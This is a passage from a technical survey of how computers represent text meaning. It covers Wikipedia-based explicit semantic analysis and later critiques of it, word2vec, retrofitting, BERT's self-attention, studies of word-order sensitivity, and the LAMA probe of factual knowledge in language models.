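On its own, "mouse" gives the most weight to the article on the rodent, and "screen" to the one on insect screens. Together, the words rank the two computing articles highest because only those articles get weight from both. The wrong senses remain, only slightly weaker, so Gabrilovich and Markovitch claimed only partial disambiguation.

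"Infection caused the fever" and "sepsis raised her temperature" had a cosine of 0 as bags of words. With Wikipedia vectors, their cosine rises above 0 because some articles use words from both sentences, as an article on sepsis surely does. But "infection caused the fever" and "fever caused the infection" still get identical vectors, since an average ignores word order. In the penicillin example, the rows for "amoxicillin" and "penicillin" will share many articles, so the program can detect that the two drugs are closely related. But it can't determine from these rows that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, or that an allergy to one rules out both.

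### Agreement with human judgements

The first test used 353 pairs of nouns. Between 13 and 16 people had rated how related each pair was, from 0 to 10. The program's score was the correlation between its ranking of the pairs and the people's ranking. The second test used 50 news items from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, each 51 to 126 words long. Students had rated all 1,225 possible pairs.

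| Method | Word pairs | News texts |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | – | 0.1–0.5 |
| WordNet | 0.35 | – |
| Latent semantic analysis | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Explicit semantic analysis, Open Directory | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Explicit semantic analysis, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.72 |

These are large gains. Gabrilovich and Markovitch split the human raters of the word pairs into two groups, whose average ratings correlated at 0.90. A correlation of 0.75 therefore closed more than half of the gap between latent semantic analysis and people.

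WordNet scored poorly partly because people had rated how related the words were, not how similar. "Coffee" and "cup" are related but not similar, and a dictionary arranged by "is a" links has little to connect them. On two older, shorter lists that people had rated for similarity, methods based on dictionaries and thesauruses scored 0.70 to 0.85, slightly better than the Wikipedia method's 0.72 and 0.82.

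The comparison with latent semantic analysis has a different weakness. For word pairs, the latent semantic analysis score was based on a much smaller encyclopedia, and for news texts, it was based on a set of news documents. Nobody had run both methods on the same text, so the table can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the collection.

### Concepts as additions to a classifier

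Two short texts often share no words, so their words may be of little use to a program comparing them. A classifier, by contrast, has labelled examples whose words are good evidence, so Gabrilovich and Markovitch thought it a mistake to replace words with concepts. They kept every word count and added concepts as extra features.

The program splits each document into words, sentences and paragraphs. For each piece, and for the whole document, it finds the ten Wikipedia articles that match best, then pools these articles as concepts. This preserves a topic that comes up only in the last paragraph and would not reach the top ten for the whole document. The program then drops the concepts that don't help separate the categories in the training documents, and trains a support vector machine on the words and the remaining concepts together.

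The selection step is necessary because the program matches text to articles by comparing word counts, so it makes the same mistakes as other word-count methods. Given the title of the 2006 paper, it produced "Encyclopedia" and "Wikipedia", but also "Tooth enamel", whose article happens to share the words "brittleness", "text" and "enhance". A classifier can tolerate such errors because the selection step removes "Tooth enamel" if it appears at random across the categories.

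The scores below are break-even points, the values at which precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) equals recall (the share of correct labels that the program assigns). OHSUMED is a collection of medical records. RCV1 is a large archive of Reuters news, and Reuters-21578 is an older, smaller one.

| Test | Words only | Words and concepts | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters-21578, full articles, 90 categories | 0.877 | 0.883 | 0.7% |
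| Reuters-21578, titles only | 0.793 | 0.803 | 1.3% |
| RCV1, one set of industries, full articles | 0.443 | 0.468 | 5.6% |
| RCV1, same set, titles only | 0.209 | 0.294 | 40.7% |
| OHSUMED, one set of categories, abstracts | 0.518 | 0.538 | 3.9% |
| OHSUMED, same set, records with only a title | 0.302 | 0.405 | 34.1% |

The last rows for RCV1 and OHSUMED show the best cases of their kind. Across the five sets of medical categories, the gain on titles ranged from 4.3% to 34.1%. In a few of the news tests, adding Wikipedia concepts made results slightly worse.

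Adding Wikipedia concepts helps short texts most because long texts tend to include the relevant background already. A three-word headline about Bernanke's appointment won't contain "bank", "inflation" or "interest rates", so adding the concept "Federal Reserve" provides missing context. A full report will contain those words, so the added concept is mostly redundant.

Small categories gain for a related reason. Suppose a category for antibiotics has five training titles that together name four drugs, and a new title names a fifth. The classifier has no weight for the fifth name, but if all five drugs lead to the article "Antibiotic", it can use the weight it learned for that concept. A large category would probably have included the fifth drug in its training documents. On full-length documents, the average gain was 2.1% when every label counted equally, which gives large categories more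 weight, and 6.7% when every category counted equally. The gains from WordNet had followed the same pattern.

Reuters-21578 barely moved because it is easy. A handful of keywords identifies most of its categories, and plain words were already scoring around 0.9.

Even in the best cases, the concepts were a poor substitute for more text. Cutting the RCV1 articles to their titles lowered the score by 0.234 points, and adding Wikipedia recovered 0.085 of that. The comparison is a bit unfair, because people labelled those articles after reading them in full, and some labels can't be guessed from the title. The medical titles are the cleanest evidence in the study because those records never had an abstract. A general encyclopedia evidently contained enough medicine to be useful even in this specialised field.

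### Concepts in search

The method did much worse at first in search, where there are no labelled examples to help weed out bad concepts. In 2011, Egozi, Markovitch and Gabrilovich, in *Concept-Based Information Retrieval using Explicit Semantic Analysis*, ran the very short queries from TREC-8 on about 528,000 documents, matching documents to queries by concepts alone. Average precision was 0.1760, compared with 0.2481 for ordinary word matching with BM25.

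Wikipedia concepts found documents that word matching could not. For "salvaging shipwreck treasure", the third result was a brief report of divers recovering artifacts from a Roman ship near Elba, which contains none of the three words. But for "Estonia economy", the engine returned a report of an Estonian cyclist's Olympic gold medal. Wikipedia's articles on Estonia at the Olympics repeat "Estonia" so often that this word alone gave them a high weight in the query, although they never mention the economy. Averaging picks out the shared sense of "mouse" and "screen" only when neither word is strong enough to dominate the average.

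Egozi and his co-authors fixed this by first running an ordinary word search. They treated its top results as relevant and its bottom results as irrelevant, and kept only the concepts that separated the two groups. This removed the sports articles from the Estonian query and brought in "Monetary policy" and "Euro". Concepts alone still performed worse than words, but an equal mix of the two scores reached 0.2864, a gain of 15.4%. Adding concepts to three of the best systems from the original TREC-8 competition improved their scores by only 4% to 9%.

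Combining any two search engines tends to improve results, so Egozi and colleagues also combined their word-based engine with three other word-based ones, each about as good as the concept search. With the best possible settings, this improved results by at most 4.2%, compared with 18.8% for adding the concepts. The concepts therefore contributed something that more word matching did not, but this control doesn't show whether it had to come from an encyclopedia.

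### Replacing Wikipedia with other collections

Gabrilovich and Markovitch had an explanation for their results. Each article treats a single topic, and the topics are fairly independent of each other, so the articles make good units of meaning. They thought this was one reason why Wikipedia had beaten the Open Directory, whose categories overlap. Stein and Anderka (2009), in *Collection-Relative Representations*, called this the concept hypothesis and tested it by keeping the method and changing the collection. (Researchers used a similar control in 2023, when they replaced the facts in knowledge graphs with random ones.)

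They built separate versions of the table from Wikipedia articles, documents that each merged ten randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, Reuters news, and random numbers. Then they repeated the comparison of the 50 Australian news texts and added a search test on TREC-8, measured by average precision. Random numbers have no meaningful idf, so the fair comparison is with Wikipedia without idf.

| Source of the table | News texts, 50,000 documents | Search, 10,000 documents |
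|---|---|---|
| None (plain word vectors) | 0.717 | 0.110 |
| Wikipedia | 0.782 | 0.160 |
| Wikipedia, ten articles merged at random | 0.768 | 0.168 |
| Reuters news | 0.802 | 0.164 |
| Wikipedia without idf | 0.732 | 0.141 |
| Random numbers without idf | 0.717 | 0.132 |

The first row most weakens the case for Wikipedia. Plain word vectors, with no outside knowledge, scored 0.717 on the texts where Gabrilovich and Markovitch had reported 0.72 for their method and at most 0.5 for word counts. Gabrilovich and Markovitch had taken the word-count figures from an earlier study rather than running that test themselves. Stein and Anderka presented both sets of results in their conference slides but didn't explain the difference. The two groups may have prepared the texts differently. Against the stronger baseline, Wikipedia's advantage shrinks from at least 0.22 to about 0.065.

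The merged articles and the Reuters news then count heavily against the concept hypothesis. A document made of ten unrelated articles is about nothing in particular, and a news archive is no encyclopedia, yet both did about as well as clean articles. A little algebra makes this less surprising. Write A for the table and d₁ and d₂ for the word vectors of two texts. Their concept vectors are Aᵀd₁ and Aᵀd₂, and the dot product of these is

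(Aᵀd₁) · (Aᵀd₂) = d₁ᵀ (A Aᵀ) d₂

The matrix A Aᵀ has one entry for every pair of words. Each entry is the sum, over all articles, of the product of the two words' weights, so it is large when the words often occur in the same articles. For comparing texts, the method therefore amounts to counting which words occur together, and it belongs to the same family as latent semantic analysis. Gabrilovich and Markovitch had denied using Wikipedia to collect such statistics. Their denial concerned classification, where the identity no longer holds because only the ten best concepts are kept, but it is hard to maintain for the comparison of texts.

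Merging articles does little harm for the same reason. "Fever" and "carburettor" may land in one merged document by accident, but "fever" and "infection" occur together in many documents, so the accidents hardly matter when there are enough documents. In a small collection they do matter, and keeping articles separate helps. A thousand merged documents scored 0.738, while ten thousand single articles, containing about as much text, scored 0.784.

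Stein and Anderka also took the random vectors as evidence that the content of the collection is secondary. On the news texts the opposite reading is better. When the weights are random, the products for two different words are as often negative as positive and cancel out, which leaves each word matching only itself. That is the plain comparison again, and the score duly settles at exactly 0.717. Random numbers added nothing, while every collection of real text added something. (The cancellation doesn't account for the search test, where random numbers scored 0.132 and plain vectors 0.110. But 0.110 is a feeble baseline, less than half of what Egozi and colleagues got from ordinary word matching on TREC-8.)

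The evidence still supports the claim that a large body of outside text helps, but even that needs qualifying. On the news texts, removing idf cuts Wikipedia's advantage over the baseline from 0.065 to 0.015, for a score of 0.732. The baseline had no idf either, and Stein and Anderka reported no plain run that did, so some of the 0.065 may come from better word weights rather than from Wikipedia. The collection also did not have to be vast. Going from 1,000 Wikipedia articles to 10,000 raised the score from 0.742 to 0.784, and going on to 200,000 raised it no further.

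Egozi and colleagues objected that Anderka and Stein had tried only one task, on 50 similar news items, and that this might be why a news archive came out best. The single-task objection doesn't apply to *Collection-Relative Representations*, which also includes the search test, though the TREC-8 documents in that test are mostly news too. The explanation for the news archive's result is probably right. If Reuters won because it resembles the texts being compared, the best source of background for a field may be other writing from that field. Schütze and Pedersen's use of word senses drawn from the collection they were searching had earlier suggested the same thing.

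Later work on the method fits the view that it matters little how tidy the collection is. In *A Semantic Relatedness Measure Based on Combined Encyclopedic, Ontological and Collocational Knowledge*, filtering Wikipedia's words, sentences and sections brought no improvement, but adding WordNet and data on words that often occur together raised the score on the 353 word pairs from 0.75 to 0.79. *Insights into explicit semantic analysis* (2011) used a probabilistic model of the word weights to explain how the size and make-up of the collection affect the similarity scores.

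*Machine Learning with World Knowledge* (Song and Roth, 2017) describes two ways to link texts that share few words. Its example pairs a sentence about Obama announcing his candidacy with one about Bush presenting himself as a compassionate conservative. A program can learn from large amounts of other text that the words in the two sentences appear in similar contexts, or it can look up in a database of facts that both men were president of the United States. Gabrilovich and Markovitch's method works in the first way when it compares whole texts, although they presented it as a way to use recorded human knowledge.

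Short-text classification, an important use of explicit semantic analysis, never got such a control. Stein and Anderka didn't rerun those tests, where the gains had been largest and the baseline was Gabrilovich and Markovitch's own. The 34% gain on medical titles may come from knowledge that only an encyclopedia spells out, such as which drugs are antibiotics. It may equally come from drug names appearing alongside related words, which would happen in any large collection of medical writing. OHSUMED itself contains 233,445 records with abstracts, so anyone could have built a table from those and compared it with the one built from Wikipedia.

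## From fixed word vectors to models that read words in context (2013–2021)

If almost any large collection of text can link "fever" with "temperature", an obvious way to do better is to use more text. Latent semantic analysis and the Wikipedia method both start from a table of words and documents, which becomes unwieldy when the collection has billions of words. Google's word2vec program needs no such table. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) reported in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* that it could train on more than 100 billion words in a day on one machine.

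### Learning a vector by predicting neighbours

word2vec gives every word a vector of a few hundred numbers and adjusts the numbers until each word is good at predicting the words around it. In the version known as skip-gram, the program maximizes

(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ)

Here T is the number of words in the text, and j runs from −c to c, leaving out 0, so the inner sum covers c words on each side. Every word w has two vectors, v_w for predicting and v′_w for being predicted. The probability of finding the word o near w is

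p(o | w) = exp(v′ₒ · v_w) / Σᵤ exp(v′ᵤ · v_w)

where u runs over the whole vocabulary.

"Fever" and "temperature" both have neighbours such as "patient", "high" and "degrees". The model can give these neighbours a high probability only if the vectors for "fever" and "temperature" both have large dot products with the same v′ vectors, so training moves the two words' vectors towards each other without a dictionary or labelled examples.

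The sum over the vocabulary can have millions of terms, so in practice the program uses a shortcut called negative sampling. For each real neighbour o it draws k random words and learns to tell them apart from o, by maximizing

log σ(v′ₒ · v_w) + Σᵢ log σ(−v′ᵢ · v_w)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and i runs over the random words. Two to five of them are enough for a large collection. The program also skips most occurrences of common words. It drops a word that makes up a share f of the text with probability 1 − √(t/f), where t is about 0.00001, so a word that accounts for 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. The reasoning is the same as for idf: nearly every word has "the" nearby, so finding "the" next to "France" is no clue to what "France" means.

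The resulting vectors also capture some facts. If you take the vector for "Madrid", subtract "Spain" and add "France", the nearest remaining word is "Paris". After training on a billion words of news, the program solved about 61% of such analogies, some of them grammatical ("quick" is to "quickly" as "slow" is to what?). Sums of vectors often make sense too, because

exp(v′ · (a + b)) = exp(v′ · a) × exp(v′ · b)

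so the sum of two words favours contexts that are probable for both. "Russian" plus "river" lands close to "Volga River". Averaging Wikipedia rows picked out the computing senses of "mouse" and "screen" in much the same way.

### What a fixed vector leaves out

The formula for p(o | w) doesn't contain the offset j, so word2vec ignores whether a neighbour came before or after the word. Programs usually represent a text by averaging its word vectors, which also discards order, so "infection caused the fever" and "fever caused the infection" have a cosine of 1. Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged this "indifference to word order". They also pointed out that nobody can work out what "Air Canada" is from "air" and "Canada". To handle such phrases, they treated words that occur together unusually often as a single word, which works for names and fixed expressions but not for sentences.

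"Pen" gets a single vector, which has to predict both "ink" and "playground". *Incorporating Extra Knowledge to Enhance Word Embedding*, a survey by Roy and Pan, describes attempts to give each sense its own vector. These sense vectors did better than single vectors, but they needed an outside list of senses and often a program to disambiguate the text, a task that had given WordNet's users so much trouble. The survey also notes that vectors show that two words are related but rarely show how. It is much easier to find from the vectors that "kitten" is close to "cat" than that a kitten is a young cat.

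Opposites are a special case of this problem. "Enjoyable" and "dull" can both appear after "the film was", so a method that bases each word's vector on the words around it tends to give them similar vectors.

### Correcting vectors with a list of synonyms

One way to bring a dictionary back in is to train the vectors first and adjust them afterwards. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, start with a trained vector q̂ᵢ for each word and look for new vectors qᵢ that minimize

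Σᵢ [ αᵢ |qᵢ − q̂ᵢ|² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ |qᵢ − qⱼ|² ]

where j runs over the words that the dictionary links to word i. The first term keeps a word near its trained position, and the second pulls it towards its synonyms. The program goes through the words about ten times, and each time replaces qᵢ with

qᵢ = (αᵢ q̂ᵢ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ qⱼ) / (αᵢ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ)

They set αᵢ to 1 and βᵢⱼ to 1 divided by the number of links that word i has. Each word's new vector is then the midpoint between its trained vector and the average of its synonyms' vectors. If two words are linked only to each other and start at 0 and 1 on a line, they settle at 1/3 and 2/3, a third as far apart as before. A word missing from the dictionary keeps its trained vector.

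Adjusting skip-gram vectors in this way had these effects:

| Test | Before | With automatic paraphrases | With WordNet synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym questions, % correct | 85.3 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| 353 word pairs, correlation × 100 | 65.6 | 70.0 | 65.6 |
| Film-review sentences, % correct | 81.2 | 82.1 | 81.9 |
| Grammatical analogies, % correct | 73.9 | 71.6 | 60.3 |

The synonym questions are the same 80 on which latent semantic analysis had scored 64.4%. The gain there is large, but a list of synonyms would be expected to help with a synonym test. On film reviews, a more practical use of the vectors, the gain is about 16 sentences out of 1,821. Also, the more useful list was compiled by software rather than by hand. The software used translated texts and assumed that two English words mean the same if they line up with the same foreign word. These results are therefore weaker evidence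 for dictionaries than they first appear.

The formula has no term that pushes words apart, so opposites can separate only indirectly, as each moves towards its own synonyms. Other methods in Roy and Pan's survey add such a term for opposites. "Pen" still has only one vector, which its synonyms now pull in two directions.

### How self-attention changes the vector for "pen"

BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, computes a new vector for a word every time the word occurs. It starts with one fixed vector per word, much like word2vec, and passes the whole sentence through a stack of layers. In a step called self-attention, each layer recomputes every word's vector as a weighted average over all the words in the sentence.

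To find the weights, the network multiplies the current vector of each word i by three learned matrices, which gives a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Then

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

new vector of word i = Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A word j whose key fits word i's query well has a large influence on word i's new vector.

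A toy version shows the effect. It considers only two words in each sentence, uses each word's own vector as its query, key and value, and omits √d. Each invented vector has two numbers, the first for writing and the second for small children, so "pen" is (1, 1), "ink" is (2, 0) and "baby" is (0, 2). In "The pen leaked ink", the dot product of "pen" with itself is 2 and its dot product with "ink" is also 2, so each gets a weight of one half and the new vector for "pen" is (1.5, 0.5). In "The baby sat in the pen", the same calculation gives (0.5, 1.5). The cosine between the two occurrences of "pen" has dropped from 1 to 0.6 without using a list of senses.

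The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of matrices called heads. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* that different heads relate words in different ways, which may reflect grammar, meaning or distance. Later layers average vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, so one word can influence another through a third.

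An average ignores word order. With the calculation described so far, "pen" would get the same vector in "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen", so Bar-Hillel's argument would still apply. BERT therefore adds a second learned vector to each word, based on the word's position in the text. The weights can then depend on position as well as meaning. Without these position vectors, such a network is essentially a very large bag of words (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022, *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*).

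All these numbers come from training on one task. The training program hides about 15% of the words in ordinary text and adjusts the network to give the hidden words a high probability. The network is better at filling the gap in "The baby threw his toys out of the ___" if it uses "baby" and "toys". word2vec also learns from neighbouring words, but BERT can use the entire passage on both sides of the gap, including the order of the words. GPT-2 and its successors predict the next word instead, so each word's vector can't draw on the words after it. In "The pen leaked ink", "ink" comes too late to affect the vector for "pen". To adapt BERT to a particular use, a researcher adds a small classifier on top and continues training on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning.

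### Telling word senses apart

Ng and Lee's program from the 1990s chose the right WordNet sense 63.7% of the time. A later test, Words in Context, does not use a list of senses. The task is to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A fixed vector for the word is useless because it is identical in both. Guessing gets 50%, and Ravishankar and colleagues report 67.4% for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

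The two results can't be compared directly, because a program in the older test had to choose among all the senses in a dictionary. Neither is close to perfect. But RoBERTa learned to make the distinction mostly from plain text, with no sense labels until fine-tuning, and it isn't limited to the senses listed in a dictionary. Early search engines were harmed by having to make an all-or-nothing choice, since a program that picked the wrong synset discarded the right one. A vector that depends on context avoids this problem because it can move part of the way towards one sense.

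### Shuffling the test sentences

A classifier built on BERT may make little use of word order, even though BERT has access to it. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT and two similar models on tasks from GLUE, then the standard collection of language-understanding tests. They kept only examples that a model had answered correctly, balanced the two possible answers, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Accuracy was therefore 100% before shuffling, and a model that relied completely on word order should fall to 50%.

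| Task | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|
| Is this sentence grammatical? | 50.7% |
| Does the second text follow from the first? | 75.7% |
| Do these two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% |
| Do these two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% |
| Is this film review positive? | 84.0% |
| Does this passage answer the question? | 89.4% |

Only the grammar task seemed to require word order. The models did well on the other tasks by using single words. In film reviews, the tone of the most important word predicted the answer at least 60% of the time. In tasks with two texts, some attention heads matched similar words across the texts, regardless of their position.

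Anyone can see that "the film thrilling performances are 's" comes from a favourable review, so Pham and colleagues were too strict in expecting a model with real understanding to reject shuffled sentences or do no better than chance on them. Swapping two nouns is a fairer test. "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" is clearly not the question the writer asked, yet after such swaps the models kept 86.9% of their answers about whether two questions were duplicates.

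A better explanation is that word order is often redundant. "Ate", "boy", "the", "the" and "apple" can form only one sensible sentence. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy, 2024) measured how much a scrambled sentence reveals about the original. The more it revealed, the more consistently models gave the same answer for both versions. For film reviews, the answer almost never changed. When models had to decide whether one text follows from another, consistency fell to nearly random if the scrambled words revealed little about the original. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) found that a language model can often put the words back in order, after which performance on the task suffers little or not at all. This redundancy helps explain why word counts had worked so well for so long.

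### Training on shuffled sentences

The models in these tests had learned from normal text. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, removed order from the training itself. They trained RoBERTa from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia in which they had moved every word of every sentence to a new place. For comparison, they trained one version on the original text and another on the original text without position vectors. Then they fine-tuned each on tasks with normal word order. Ravishankar and colleagues later gave the same models harder tests, which supply the last two rows here:

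| Test | Normal text | Shuffled text | No position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review tone | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| Same meaning, with words swapped | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |
| Singular or plural verb, no fine-tuning | 91.2 | 59.0 | – |
| Missing name in a news story | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| Who does the pronoun refer to? | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

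Training on shuffled text lowered scores by an average of only 3.3 points across the accuracy-based tasks in the original study. Training on random words, drawn by frequency so that no sentence had a topic, lowered them by 18. Sinha and colleagues concluded that such models mostly learn which words occur together. If so, BERT has much in common with latent semantic analysis and with the Wikipedia method as Stein and Anderka reinterpreted it.

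But the pairs in the third row differ mainly in word order, like the two sentences about infection and fever, and the shuffled model still scored 89.7. It must have learned to use order during fine-tuning. To check this, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples too, and scores fell noticeably on most tasks, including this one. The verb test involves no fine-tuning. The model must choose "is" or "are" when another noun stands between the subject and the verb, and the shuffled model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. So word order in pre-training matters little only when labelled examples can make up for its absence.

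Ravishankar and colleagues found that the training text wasn't fully shuffled. RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces, so "amoxicillin" might become "amox" and "icillin". The words were shuffled before they were split, so these pieces stayed side by side and in order, and a model could learn from them which positions are adjacent. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. Weaker traces of order remained in small models trained on text shuffled after splitting, because certain words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

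They also object to the choice of tasks. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", readers need to know who did the explaining before they can tell who "he" is. On tests of this kind, the model trained on normal text scored 12.9 points above guessing and the one trained on shuffled text 5.7, so shuffling removed more than half of the advantage. Across the harder tasks, shuffling lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, much more than the drop on GLUE, though even the normal model was rather bad at pronouns.

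### Word order in later models

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) points out that nearly all of this work predates models tuned to follow instructions. People normally use these models without fine-tuning them for a task, so the models have less opportunity to learn the shortcuts of a particular data set. They also usually lack labelled examples from which to learn word order, so the verb test above is a better guide to them than the GLUE scores.

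Denning and colleagues compared the vectors of whole sentences in BERT, GPT-2 and two larger models from 2023, Llama 2 and Persimmon. For 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", they measured whether the vector was closer to that of a sentence with the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") or one with the roles reversed ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models the reversed sentence was closer, whereas about 120 students who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the sentence with the same meaning to be more similar. Some attention heads in BERT still reliably distinguished who did what to whom across a dozen sentence patterns, but this information had less influence on the overall vector than grammatical form did. Comparing texts by the cosine of such vectors may therefore rate "infection caused the fever" and its reverse as nearly identical.

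Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, give word order a larger role. They measured how far 16 models, including recent ones from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, agree about which sentences are similar. Agreement was 0.47 for normal sentences, 0.44 for paraphrases and 0.22 for scrambled sentences. It fell much further with scrambling, which keeps every word, than with paraphrasing, which changes many of them, so the agreement evidently depends on more than vocabulary. Part of the drop for scrambled sentences may only reflect differences in how the models process nonsense.

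Some recent models are too sensitive to word order. Hindi and Malayalam speakers can move phrases around without changing a sentence's meaning. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) reordered the phrases in 1,319 school maths questions, keeping closely connected words together. In Hindi, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 84.0% to 73.6%, and that of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 56.6% to 25.4%. Another AI model grouped the words and checked that the questions were still solvable, so a few of the failures may be due to bad questions, but it is hard to explain drops of this size in all six models that way.

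Word order still hardly matters when a text is redundant enough. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) scrambled the words of the reasoning that models write before answering competition maths problems, then had models answer from the scrambled text. They were right 62% to 90% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% when random words replaced the reasoning, presumably because the key numbers were still there. By contrast, four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean contain little redundancy and have only one correct order. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to unscramble such expressions. The models' success depended on how many characters were still next to their original neighbours.

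### Why opposites stay close together

Reading in context solves the problem of "pen" by letting neighbouring words alter its vector. The same mechanism can make two different words look alike when their neighbours are the same. Zhu and Mao (2025), in *Domain Lexical Knowledge-based Word Embedding Learning for Text Classification under Small Data*, measured this in BERT:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Words compared | Cosine |
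|---|---|---|---|
| The film was immensely enjoyable | The film was immensely dull | enjoyable, dull | 0.78 |
| The film was immensely enjoyable | A sentence that calls something an enjoyable choice for children | enjoyable, enjoyable | 0.48 |

BERT's vector for "enjoyable" is closer to the vector for its opposite in a matching sentence than to its own vector in a different sentence. Masked-word training does little to separate the two words, since either could fill the gap after "immensely". Zhu and Mao also ran 900 positive and 1,518 negative words through BERT one at a time, without a surrounding sentence. The average cosine similarity was 0.667 between two positive words, 0.688 between two negative words, and 0.669 between a positive and a negative word.

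The sentence pairs are only a handful of examples, and the raw cosines may exaggerate the problem, because a few positions in a vector can have very large values for every sentence and dominate the result. Denning and colleagues corrected for this in their own measurements. A classifier can still tell the words apart when their cosine is 0.78, because it can learn to put weight on the positions where they differ. With plain BERT vectors and all the training data, one of Zhu and Mao's classifiers labelled 88.0% of film-review sentences correctly.

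Their remedy resembles retrofitting. They took lists of positive and negative words, or collected lists for other tasks from WordNet and ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations between words. They then trained a small network to move words from the same list together and words from different lists apart, and attached its output to the BERT vector. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.2% with all the film-review data, and from 83.6% to 86.2% with a fifth of it. In the earlier WordNet and Wikipedia experiments, outside knowledge had also helped most when examples were scarce.

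Some of the reported gains are much larger, but they have another cause. On a task of sorting questions by type, using a fifth of the data, one classifier improved from 26% to 95%. The other three classifiers scored between 91% and 95% with plain BERT vectors on the same data, so the 26% was the result of a failure to train. The experiments also lacked a control with randomly labelled word lists, which would have shown how much of the smaller gains came from the meanings of the words rather than from longer vectors and an extra network.

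### What reading in context repairs

Reading in context repairs the loss of word sense more directly than it repairs the other three losses. "Temperature" now has different vectors in a ward note and a bread recipe, although the Words in Context scores show that models often miss finer distinctions. Word2vec had already largely repaired the loss of sameness of meaning. BERT keeps that repair and its main defect, which is that words can have similar vectors because they are interchangeable in a sentence rather than because they mean the same thing.

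Models that read words in context can use word order, which is lost when word vectors are averaged. A model fine-tuned on suitable examples can distinguish "infection caused the fever" from "fever caused the infection". It may not learn to do this if single words are enough to get the training examples right, and the cosine similarity between sentence vectors may still not reflect the difference.

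Attention can connect "penicillin" with "amoxicillin" in the sentence about the allergic patient, but it can't supply the unstated fact that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. If BERT has that fact, it learned it from other training text and stored it in its weights.

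## Testing pre-trained models for common sense and facts (2019 onwards)

A model needs either the right fact or a lucky guess to fill the gap in "Amoxicillin is a kind of ___". Pre-training gives a network an enormous number of such gaps to fill, many of them names, places, dates and materials. Storing facts helps the network predict these words, so pre-training should lead it to store facts in its weights. Researchers call facts that a model can produce this way, without looking anything up, "parametric knowledge".

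The argument is sound but incomplete, because training rewards the right word however the network arrives at it. After "Dante was born in", a network could reasonably guess an Italian city just because Dante is an Italian name. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, therefore tested what the models of the day could recall. They hoped that a model might one day replace a database of facts. Building such a database from text takes several programs run in sequence, and their errors accumulate. Someone also has to decide beforehand which relations to record.

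### From a triple to a blank

Researchers call a test of this kind a probe. Petroni and colleagues named theirs LAMA, for "language model analysis". It starts from triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and works in four steps:

1. For each relation, a person writes one template, such as "[S] was born in [O]".
2. A program puts the subject into the template and hides the object, which gives "Dante was born in ___".
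3. The model, without any fine-tuning, gives a probability to every word on a fixed list of about 21,000.
4. The program ranks the words, leaving out any other correct answers, and checks where the expected one comes.

The list contains only words in every tested model's vocabulary. This makes the comparison fair, but it limits the probe to facts with a one-word answer. The main score is the percentage of facts for which the model ranks the expected word first, averaged over the relations.

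| Source of the facts | Always the commonest answer | A program that reads Wikipedia | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births and deaths (3 relations) | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Wikidata (41 relations) | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet (16 relations) | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |
| 305 reading-test questions | – | 37.5 | 17.4 |

BERT-large is the larger of the two original versions of BERT, and Wikidata is a public database of general facts. In the first two rows, the competing program read the sentences that state the facts and had a lot of help matching names. BERT was trained on Wikipedia but had to answer from its weights alone, so it is remarkable that it came within two points of the competitor on Wikidata. On the reading-test questions, the competitor used TF-IDF to find articles, then read them, and scored twice as high as BERT.

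BERT-large's score on Wikidata is less impressive when compared with that of a program that always gives the most common answer for each relation. The program would score 22.0%, about two-thirds of BERT-large's score. The gap varies greatly with the type of relation. BERT-large scored 74.5% and the program 1.8% on relations where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with countries and their capitals. That difference is hard to explain without stored facts, although it rests on only two relations. BERT-large scored 24.3% and the program 22.0% on relations where a subject can have many objects and an object many subjects.

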